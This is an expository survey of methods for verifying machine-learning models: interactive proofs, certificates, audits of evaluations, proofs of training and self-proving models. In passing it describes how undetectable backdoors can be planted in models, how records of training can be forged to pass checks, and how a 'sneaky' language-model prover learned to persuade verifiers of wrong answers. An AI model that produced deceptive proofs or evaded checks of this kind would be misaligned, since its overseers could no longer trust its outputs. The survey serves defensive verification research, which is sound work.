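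With a single threshold, checking takes as much data as learning. Suppose instead that the clinic divides its patients into d groups, and the model has a separate threshold for each. The prover sends one certificate per group, and together these list the claimed shares of patients in 2d regions. Estimating each share separately would take about d examples, as many as learning the thresholds. The verifier instead tests whether the claimed shares as a whole fit its data, which takes about √d examples. For 10,000 groups, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

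The simplest tests of this kind count pairs of examples that fall in the same region. As with shared birthdays, such pairs start to appear when the sample size is about the square root of the number of regions, and they are more common if the true shares are more uneven than claimed.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that meeting even this looser standard without a prover takes roughly d examples, so the saving comes from the prover's help and not from the factor of two.

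### Questions with known answers

The prover may also have a better kind of data than the verifier. For instance, a laboratory acting as the prover can test any compound it chooses, while the verifier may have results only for random compounds. Goldwasser and colleagues designed an interactive version of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a well-known method from cryptography, for this situation.

Let f be an unknown function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. The *parity* of a set of positions is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. Every such f is a weighted combination of parities, and for many useful functions, including small decision trees, a few parities have most of the weight. Given those parities, the verifier can estimate their weights from random examples. Finding them is hard because there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities for strings of just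 100 bits, and researchers believe no efficient method can do it from random examples alone.

Finding the set of positions is much easier with chosen inputs. Suppose f is the parity of positions 1 and 3 in strings of three bits. Then f(101) = 0 and f(001) = 1. Flipping position 1 changes the value, so position 1 is in the set. Flipping position 2 instead gives f(111) = 0, the same value as f(101), so position 2 is not in the set. A realistic function agrees with any one parity on only somewhat more than half of all inputs, so the verifier needs many such comparisons and takes a majority vote.

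A dishonest prover could hide position 1 by reporting f(001) = 0. To catch this, the verifier starts with random examples whose labels it already has. It flips one secret position in each and combines the results into a much larger set of inputs. It then asks the prover for the value of f at every input that differs from a member of this set in exactly one position. These inputs include the original examples, since flipping the secret position again restores them. The prover cannot tell which inputs are the original examples, so if it lies often, one of its lies will eventually contradict a label the verifier has.

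A single round catches such a prover with only a small probability, so the verifier needs many rounds. For 100 bits, parities with a weight of at least 0.1, and a soundness error of 1%, the verifier needs hundreds of thousands of random examples and more than 100 trillion answers from the prover, according to the formulas in the proof. This is far less than 2¹⁰⁰ but still impractical. The protocol also assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the labels contain no noise.

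### How much data a proof can save

The amount of data needed for learning depends mainly on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number d of points that its models can label in every possible way. A single threshold has VC dimension 1, because no threshold classifies the lower of two marker values as ill and the higher as healthy. With a separate threshold for each of d groups, the VC dimension is d. Learning takes about d/ε² examples.

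Mutreja and Shafer (2026) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that for every class the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, if d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, learning takes 4 million examples and verification at least 40,000. Before this result, it was conceivable that verification for some classes needed only about log d examples.

The square root comes from the difficulty of telling two cases apart. Both involve d points that the class can label in every way. In the first, a point's label is a fresh coin toss each time the point comes up, so no model has an error below 50%. In the second, each point has a preferred label that comes up slightly more often than the other, so some model does a little better. The verifier doesn't know the preferred labels, so seeing each point once doesn't help it distinguish the cases. It has to see some points at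 least twice, and repeats become common only after about √d examples. A prover who knows the whole distribution can't remove this obstacle, because a dishonest prover could make the same claims in either case.

For some classes, this bound is nearly achievable. Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol for models that predict illness when the marker lies in any of d intervals. The prover divides the marker's range into about d/ε small pieces and sends a summary of the distribution over them. The verifier tests the summary with about √d/ε^2.5 examples and can then use it to find a nearly best model, without losing a factor of two in the error. The honest prover needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, far more than learning takes.

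However, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed another class for which verification takes about as many examples as learning, at least if the accepted model has to belong to the class.

For common types of neural network, the VC dimension d is at least roughly the number of weights. With a billion weights, √d is about 32,000, and for ε = 0.05 the lower bound is around 13 million examples, ignoring constant factors. This bound is for the worst-case distribution, so real data may require fewer examples. But the known protocols cover much simpler classes than neural networks.

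The usual ways of training a network also don't guarantee a nearly best model, so even an honest company might not have one. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to an algorithm. The accepted model's error must be at most ε above the average error that a named algorithm would achieve on D. This requirement is weaker, but a company could meet it more often.

### Public certificates for anyone's data

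An interactive proof convinces one verifier, and the prover may have to do a lot of computation for each new verifier. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) lets the prover publish a single certificate that every user can check against their own data.

Their method applies to algorithms that use data only through averages. A *statistical query* is a request for the frequency in D of a property such as "over 60, marker above 0.7, and ill". The answer may be off by up to τ. Many learning methods fit this pattern. One is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. The queries are *adaptive*, meaning each may depend on earlier answers.

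Adaptive queries need more data than queries fixed in advance. Suppose an analyst has records of 100 patients with thousands of irrelevant traits. Some traits will match the illness by chance. If the analyst selects those traits and then tests their combined predictive power on the same 100 patients, they will seem far more predictive than they are. The best known methods for answering k adaptive queries need about √k/τ² examples, and this dependence on k is essentially the best possible. If all k queries are fixed before the data is drawn, about log k/τ² examples are enough.

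The certificate exploits this difference. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, it works as follows:

1. The prover runs the algorithm on its own data and records the answer to every query.
2. It publishes the resulting model and the list of answers.
3. The user reruns the algorithm, taking the answers from the list instead of from data, and rejects if the algorithm does not produce the published model.
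4. The user estimates all the answers from their own examples and rejects if any listed answer is too far off.

By the last step the queries are fixed, so the user can check them all with one modest sample. The user's estimates are accurate to within τ/3, and the user tolerates differences of up to 2τ/3 between these estimates and the listed answers, so every answer on an accepted list is within τ of its true value on the user's own distribution. The algorithm works with any answers that accurate, so the published model is a valid result for this user.

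With k = 1,000,000 queries and τ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the prover needs √k/τ² = 1,000 × 10,000, or 10 million examples. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the user needs about 14 × 10,000, or 140,000 examples. The certificate contains one answer per query, each about log₂(1/τ) ≈ 6.6 bits long, for a total of about 0.8 megabytes. It doesn't have to list the queries, because the user's rerun regenerates them.

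The user doesn't have to know where the prover's data came from. If a hospital's patients differ from the company's in a way that noticeably changes any of the answers, the hospital rejects. If it accepts, the guarantee holds for its own patients. The model may still work well at a hospital that rejects it, because the method guarantees acceptance only if the two distributions are the same.

The small sample is enough only if the user's examples are independent of the certificate. If the company could see the examples, or revise its certificate after each rejection and be tested on the same ones again, it could fit its answers to them, and the problem of adaptive queries would return.

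The certificate saves data but no computation, because the user has to rerun the whole algorithm. Mutreja and Shafer point out that a verifier can generally hand most of its computation back to the prover and check it with a standard proof of computation. For the training of a large model, producing that proof would currently take the prover a very large amount of extra computation.

The prover must also not be free to pick the algorithm's random numbers, so Ngo and Kim derive them from a hash, as in the Fiat–Shamir method. They divide the algorithm into *epochs*, each of which draws fresh random numbers only at its start. If a prover can evaluate the hash t times, the bound on the soundness error grows by a factor of about t for one epoch and t³/6 for three. An algorithm that starts from random weights and makes no later random choices has one epoch. Training that picks a new random batch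 of examples at every step has as many epochs as steps, so the method does not cover the way companies usually train large networks.

Proving that a model is close to the best in a rich class can be impossible in practice with this family of protocols because it can take too many queries, even though it takes little data. A verifier can check k queries with about log k/τ² examples, but PAC verification of a class with VC dimension d needs at least about √d/ε² examples. If τ is about as large as ε, log k must be at least proportional to √d, so k is at least exponential in √d. For d = 10,000, that is around 2¹⁰⁰ queries, ignoring constants. It is more realistic to certify that the model is a valid result of a particular algorithm.

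### Two provers with opposing interests

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how a user can choose between two models with the help of two rival provers, at least one of them honest. A user who only has to make this choice does not need to know how good the best model in a class is. In one example, a researcher compares two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction can mean producing and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

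About 10,000 random inputs, ignoring constant factors, are enough for the researcher to pick a model whose error is at most one percentage point above the other's. The researcher sends the inputs to both provers, who report each model's predictions and the true outcomes. If the provers disagree about any value, the researcher checks that one value and then relies on the prover who was right, so the whole procedure takes at most one experiment. With a single untrusted prover, the researcher would need about 100 outcomes that the prover doesn't know the researcher has.

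Very accurate models are harder to compare. If one model errs once in a million inputs and the other twice, 10,000 random inputs will probably show no difference. Canetti and colleagues solve this by sampling only from the inputs on which the models disagree. The provers help find these inputs, and the protocol ensures the sample is fair. For simple right-or-wrong predictions on uniformly random inputs, the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, and the protocol still queries only one true label. But the provers may need exponentially many evaluations, and under standard assumptions about hard problems, no general method avoids this.

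The result is only a comparison, so both models may be bad. The guarantee also fails if the two provers tell the same lie, which is a real concern if they are AI systems with similar training.

### Checking a company's evaluation results

Regulators and customers often ask for something simpler than proof that a model is close to the best, such as evidence that a published test result is true. Checking such a result is easy in principle, but it can be expensive if experts have to judge every answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shifts most of this work to the model's owner.

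Suppose a company claims that its model answers 80% of patients' questions correctly, and an auditor wants to reject the claim if the true figure is 78% or less. The auditor sends 10,000 random questions, and the company returns a verdict on each answer. To make 78% look like 80%, the company has to falsify about 200 verdicts. If the auditor has experts recheck 230 random answers, the chance that they find no false verdicts is about 1%. In general, to detect a discrepancy of g, the auditor needs about 1/g evaluations and the company about 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot do this with substantially fewer evaluations. Their full protocol mainly reduces the amount of data that the two parties exchange.

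The same method covers any claim about how often something happens, including rates of harmful replies and differences in error between groups of people. If a group makes up 1% of the records, a claim about it takes about 100 times as many evaluations by the auditor and 10,000 times as many by the company as an equally precise claim about all the records, unless they can sample from the group directly.

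For questions from real patients, the auditor still has to collect the whole sample. No interaction can reduce the sample below about 1/g² questions, except for rates close to 0% or 100%. If a public program generates the questions, the auditor only has to generate the ones it rechecks. The company can evaluate one set of questions for all auditors, as long as the set is determined by something like a lottery draw held after the company has fixed the model and the criteria. The certificate then describes the model's performance on generated questions, which may differ from its performance on real ones.

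The company's and the auditor's experts may also disagree honestly. If they differ on 1% of answers, the protocol can detect only discrepancies of more than 2%. The protocol assumes that the company cannot change the model after seeing the questions, so the company would have to commit to the weights first.

### Paying people for their training data

Some proposals would pay people according to how much their data influenced a model. *Data attribution* gives each training example a score. The sum of the scores for any subset of the data predicts the output of a model trained on that subset. Calculating the scores can require training a huge number of models. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) mentions a project that trained three million small image classifiers.

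A company that owes people money has a reason to cheat, for example by halving every score. A contributor could retrain the model on a few random subsets and find a mean squared error of 0.22 in the scores. This would not expose the fraud, because the contributor doesn't know that the correct scores would have an error of 0.022. As with the clinic, the contributor has to compare the scores with the best possible ones.

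An existing algorithm can estimate the smallest possible error without finding the best scores. It takes about 1/ε³ retrainings, or 8,000 for ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Karchmer and colleagues have the prover do part of this work and the verifier spot-check it, which reduces the verifier's share to about 1/ε² retrainings, or 400. This number does not grow with the size of the dataset. The company could still favour some contributors slightly, as long as this raised the error by less than ε. For a large language model, even 400 training runs are far more than a contributor could afford.

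### Good average error and rare bad behaviour

Most of these results are theorems about how many examples or evaluations a verifier needs, and researchers have tried little of this on large models. The guarantees also concern averages, so a model could be the best in its class and still behave badly on one input in a million. This flaw adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the model's error, and a random sample of 1,060 inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including such a case.

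Such rare cases matter most if someone planted them, because an attacker who knows which inputs trigger the behaviour can use them every time, however rare they are in ordinary use. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and two colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Later work showed that, for some kinds of task, one can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Couteau and colleagues note a similar limit for small changes to a model's input. Their protocol can certify how often random changes alter the model's prediction, but not that every permitted change leaves it the same.

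## From 2021: evidence of how a model was trained

A backdoor that no efficient test can find must still enter the weights during production, for example through poisoned data or an undeclared change to the training procedure. Evidence of how a company trained a model can therefore rule out some problems that tests of the finished model miss. The company has to prove that it produced the weights by running a specified procedure on the committed data, beginning from specified starting weights.

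Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If a model has a single weight w, a gradient of w − 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, training from w = 0 produces 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, approaching 1. A large model has billions of weights, and its gradient also depends on the batch, but its training history is still a sequence in which each set of weights is computed from the one before.

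*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes two groups who want such evidence. Customers who pay another company to train a model want to know that it used the agreed data and procedure. Regulators have to audit companies that keep their data and models secret. The EU's AI Act, for example, has special rules for general-purpose models whose training took more than about 10²⁵ calculations, but regulators have only the companies' own figures for this. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) adds a third group, states that might one day sign a treaty on AI development, and argues that a verification method has to exist before negotiations begin.

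### Saving checkpoints and re-running parts of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, as *checkpoints*, and record the batches and settings used between them. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, repeats the steps and compares the result with the second. In the example, the verifier might load 0.75, repeat one step and expect 0.875. Jia and colleagues wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to help people who spread their training over computers they do not control.

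Re-running everything would take as much computation as the training did, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose 5% of the segments are false, and a false segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it. One random check then misses the fraud with probability 0.95, and sixty checks all miss it with probability

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%, however long the training was. If only 1% of the segments are false, sixty checks miss them all 55% of the time, and the verifier needs about 300 checks to get back to 4.6%. A single false segment among 10,000 escapes sixty checks 99.4% of the time. This matters because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*.

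*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this check for scientists and explains what else it requires. The trainer has to commit to the whole record before learning which segments the verifier will check. If the verifier reveals its choices during training, the trainer can fake the rest of the record without being caught once the last choice is revealed. Each segment must also start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the delivered model. Otherwise the trainer could record one run honestly and deliver a model from another.

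They tested the sampling formula on networks with at most about 500,000 weights. When the last tenth of a run was fake, ten random checks should have let at most 35% of the runs pass. In 45 runs for each type of network, the share that passed ranged from 31% to 49%, depending on the type. When half of the run was fake, none passed. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fakes without re-running anything, by comparing statistics of the gradients with those of an honest run. This exposed some kinds of tampering, but records that copied genuine statistics looked almost exactly like honest ones.

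### Why false records could pass

Proof-of-learning's weak point turned out to be its assumption that a false segment always fails. Rounding differs between chips, so honest re-runs give slightly different weights, and the verifier has to accept any result within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, every number from 0.865 to 0.885 passes as the result of the third step in the example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) therefore notes that passing the check shows that a checkpoint is plausible but doesn't prove that the recorded step produced it.

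Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record takes at least as much work as training, but their analysis covered only particular strategies, such as working backwards from the final weights. Others soon found ways to construct passing records with less work. In 2023, all seven inventors of the method co-wrote a paper called *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

The original rule for choosing which segments to check was also a weakness. It favoured those in which the weights changed most, so a forger could predict which segments had to be right. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, notes that later attacks evaded this selection rule.

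Proof-of-learning had no theorem that ruled out every possible forger. Random selection fixes the weakness in how segments were chosen, but a loose tolerance can still let a fake through. Nguyen and colleagues measure a segment's error as a share of the distance the weights moved, and set the tolerance from the verifier's own honest runs. For one type of network, rounding raised the tolerance to as much as 84%. One fake passed because the verifier happened to pick a segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine. That segment's error was 58%, below the tolerance of 65%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who deliberately aim to stay within the tolerance.

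In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a different method, *proof-of-training-data*. A model tends to fit examples unusually well just after training on them, so the verifier tests each checkpoint on the data that the trainer claims to have used right before it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) groups this method with proof-of-learning as heuristics without rigorous guarantees, suitable at most for low-value tasks. The method could also miss a handful of extra examples that planted a backdoor. Later work has mostly tried either to make re-runs of training match exactly or to replace them with cryptographic proofs.

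### Two trainers and a referee

In a scheme by Arun and colleagues, a client hires two or more companies to do the same training. The client accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. The client can be the referee, even with far too little computing power to train the model.

In the one-weight example, suppose trainer A reports a final weight of 0.9375 and trainer B reports 0.925. Their records are:

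| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| Trainer B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.925 |

The referee first compares the records after step 2, where they agree, and then after step 3, where they differ. Both trainers say that step 3 started from 0.75. The referee repeats that one step, gets 0.875 and rejects B. Checking B's last step would not have revealed the error, because B calculated that step correctly from a wrong starting point.

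This is a *bisection*, like the search for the first disagreement between two providers' runs of a model. The trainers send only hashes of their weights. Verde divides the disputed range into up to 100 parts at a time instead of two, so a million steps take three rounds instead of 20. The trainers don't have to save every step, because they can re-run the disputed part and save more often, which repeats only about 1% of the training. The referee then searches in the same way for the first disputed operation within the step, and repeats just that operation. This takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

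The client gets the right result only if at least one trainer is honest, so the trainers should not share an owner or a data centre. The client also pays for the training at least twice, and every trainer sees the data and the model.

Here too, honest runs have to match to the last bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions. When RepOps multiplies matrices, it can calculate many entries of the product at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 chip, and 374% longer on a smaller T4.

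### A training run that anyone can repeat

That version of RepOps worked on one GPU at a time. Gensyn, the company behind it, has since extended it to a cluster and used it to train a language model, OPEN-1B, in public. Donaghy and colleagues report that the model has 1.6 billion parameters and took about a month to train on 48 H100 chips. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step.

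An auditor can repeat any step on a single ordinary computer, which does the work of each of the 48 chips in turn and adds up their gradients in the original order. For this to work on different brands of chip, RepOps has to remove several other differences between them. For instance, Apple's GPUs treat very small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. It also calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the numbers do not depend on how the chips share the work.

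The hashes must match exactly, so a step that used undisclosed data would almost certainly produce a detectable mismatch when repeated. But someone has to repeat that particular step, and OPEN-1B's training had 80,957 steps. Sixty random checks would have a 0.07% chance of finding a single altered one. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will divide the steps among themselves, but the volunteers have to trust RepOps, which is proprietary.

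Training was about five times slower than with PyTorch, the usual software. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it does worse on standard tests. The method also requires the developer to publish the training data, which most large AI companies would refuse to do.

### Proving every gradient step

A cryptographic proof can keep both the data and the weights secret. The prover commits to them and proves that, at each training step, it ran the model correctly on the batch, calculated the gradient correctly, and updated the weights by the stated rule. Running the model is the same calculation as in a proof of a model's answer. Calculating the gradient roughly triples the amount of matrix multiplication, because for each layer that multiplies its input X by weights W, the program needs one more product to find how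 the error depends on W and another to find how it depends on X.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed *zkDL*, an early system of this kind. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, which also combines the steps. Each new Kaizen proof shows that the latest step was correct and that the previous proof was valid, so a single short proof covers the whole training run.

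Newer systems produce proofs of *fine-tuning*, in which a company adapts an existing model. They use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. The prover must then account for changes to about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million, although every training step still runs the whole model. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced such a system in *zkLoRA* and later renamed it VeriLoRA. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents another, VFT.

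| System | Model | Time to prove one step | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 200 million parameters | under 1 minute | under 20 kB per step | – |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.10 s |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | 3 to 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 122–249 s | – | – |
| VFT (2025) | size not reported, LoRA only | 17–31 s | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 s |

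The zkDL figures come from a notice about the first version, published by IACR (2023), an association of cryptography researchers. Kaizen's time includes combining the steps, and later papers quote about 15 minutes for Kaizen. The VeriLoRA figures are from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, who put its overhead at about 1,000 times the plain step. They also found that proving one step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

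The main obstacle is therefore producing the proofs, not checking them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes about 10 million GPU-hours, or 25 days on 16,384 chips, and costs about $100 million. If proving every step took 1,000 times as much computation, it would take the same chips about 70 years and cost around $100 billion. Even this is optimistic, because the factor of 1,000 comes from fine-tuning, where most of the weights stay fixed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Mauricio Baker and others that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000, which would mean 35,000 years on the same chips.

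In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by testing only the finished model. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor picks some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the training had taken. They call this a proof of training, but it is evidence only of the result, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass.

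### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs for the largest training runs become practical if a company proves only random samples of the calculation. In their design, the company first publishes a hash that commits it to the data, the starting weights and a training specification. The specification, which stays secret, lists every operation in a training step, the number formats and the order of the data. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the company publishes these hashes. An auditor also attaches a device to the cables between the machines to hash the messages they carry. Without this device, the company could invent consistent hashes for a training run that never took place.

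The auditor can then challenge any step. The company loads the saved weights, repeats the step and uses a zkVM to prove that randomly chosen matrix entries match the published hashes and follow from their inputs. With 4,605 random entries per matrix, the chance of missing an error in 1% of the entries is about 10⁻²⁰. Freivalds' test, which checks a matrix product AB = C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, would need far less computation. It fails here because the chips round their results, and A(Br) and Cr add the same numbers in different orders, so they can differ even when the product is right.

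Proving one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest ten such proofs and 10,600 smaller challenges for a run of 100,000 steps, at a total cost of about $326,000. They expect training to become 2% to 10% more expensive, mainly because every calculation has to be repeatable. They measured the overhead of repeatability at 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, but the other figures are estimates. The measured overhead is far less than OPEN-1B's factor of five, probably because the results only have to repeat on the same kind of machine.

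The design is most convincing for limits on computing power, because exceeding such a limit by a wide margin leaves many traces. If a company used twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of finding some. Extra steps would show up as extra messages on the cables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Small changes are much harder to find, because the suggested 10,610 challenges cover at most about one step in ten, and most of them test only one operation.

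The paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody has done this yet, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The auditor's device also needs a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the calculation, and it cannot monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine. Hardware faults could also look like cheating. In a run of 10 million GPU-hours, chips would silently corrupt a result perhaps 100 to 1,000 times.

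The basic design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which frontier developers now use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype could be ready in about three years. They expect that special verification chips would take six to ten years, and states would then have to trust the few companies that make them.

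### An honest record of bad training

Like a proof about a database, a proof of training can be valid even if the data are false. A medical model trained exactly as declared will still learn wrong diagnoses if its training records contain them. Donaghy and colleagues similarly note that an audit of OPEN-1B cannot remove biases but shows people which data to search for them.

Outsiders cannot search secret training data, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose letting a company prove limited claims about it, for example that a public filter flags less than a certain share of the dataset. If the filter missed a few poisoned examples, they would become part of the committed data, and even a proof of every training step would only confirm that the company had trained on them as declared.

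Good data and a correct procedure do not guarantee good behaviour either, since nobody can reliably predict from a training procedure how a large model will act. The company may also have trained many models and submitted only the record of the one it preferred. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by keeping a public list of every attempt that a scientist submits for checking, but the list does not include attempts kept private.

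A buyer can check that the trained model is the one in use only if the proofs of the model's answers contain the same commitment to the final weights as the proof of training. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet connected all the stages, from collecting the data to answering a user.

For a treaty, the most serious gap may be undeclared training. The device on the cables observes only the cluster it is attached to, so inspectors would still need other ways to find secret data centres, such as tracking chip sales or looking for unusual power use.

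## From 2024: AI systems that prove their own outputs

A model that was trained as claimed and has a low average error can still get an individual answer wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying each answer separately. It introduces *self-proving models*, which are trained to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

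Someone first writes a verifier for one task and proves that it is complete and sound. A model is then trained to act as the prover. Its *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s, where s is the verifier's soundness error.

Verifiability is an average over inputs, and it depends on how well the training went. Soundness depends only on the verifier, and it holds for every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. If training fails completely, the model is useless because the verifier rejects almost everything, but the verifier still accepts no false answers. Soundness also holds if someone poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor in the weights.

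### Two ways to train the prover

The first method, *transcript learning*, trains the model on records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. Each record contains the answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies, and the model learns to reproduce the prover's part token by token.

These records have to come from a prover that already works. If no fast one exists, the developer can sometimes work backwards from a proof to a problem. For example, Pratt's certificate for a large prime p needs the factors of p − 1, which are usually hard to find. It is much easier to pick the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Finding a prime this way usually takes only a few attempts. But problems made this way may differ from the ones users bring, so the model may learn quirks of the construction.

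The second method is *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*. The model attempts an answer and a proof, and the developer runs the verifier. Training makes the model more likely to repeat exchanges the verifier accepts, and rejected exchanges change nothing. The method needs no existing prover, but the model can't learn until the verifier accepts one of its proofs, so Amit and colleagues start with transcripts and switch to feedback later.

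They also prove that transcript learning reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε on average, after a number of examples that grows like C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens the prover sends. Halving the proof length cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. The theorem assumes that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

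### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors, with Bézout coefficients as the proof. For 212 and 159, the model should output 53 and the coefficients 1 and −1, because 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier's soundness error is zero, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

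| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. A rejection was therefore very little evidence that an answer was wrong.

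Verifier feedback helped, but the run took a month and four days on one GPU. Adding intermediate steps worked better and took about 75 minutes. In that version, the model writes the first few steps of Euclid's method before giving the coefficients, and a simple program removes those steps before the verifier checks the proof. The trained models also proved some answers that need more steps than the transcripts showed, so they had not just learned to copy the method line by line.

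Euclid's method never fails and takes far less computation, so the experiment is useful only as a test of the training methods. So far, each task also needs its own model and verifier.

Training on automatic checks has since become standard. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in the later stages of training, though few projects yet train directly against program verifiers. Amit and colleagues regard the spread of this training as wide adoption of their second method. However, a check used in training doesn't always give the user a certificate. Many of these checks compare the model's answer with a stored correct answer, which isn't available for a new question.

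### Verifiers that learn too

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier. One response is to train the verifier as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and it rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct.

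In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The networks learned a sensible protocol in which the prover sends coordinates and the verifier checks that location. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most similar spot, and the verifier rejects it.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, because anything informative would also help the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier commits first, before either network sees the input, Anil and colleagues prove that the game's equilibria, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, are exactly the complete and sound protocols. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that this result fails if its restrictions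 on the two networks' strategies are relaxed, and proved a similar result for a game with several rounds of questions. These theorems describe only equilibria, which training may never reach.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models solving school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions hard to follow, and that people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

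They therefore trained one large model in two roles against a much smaller verifier. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds. By the end, more of the helpful solutions were correct than the original model's, and people could judge them about as well. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

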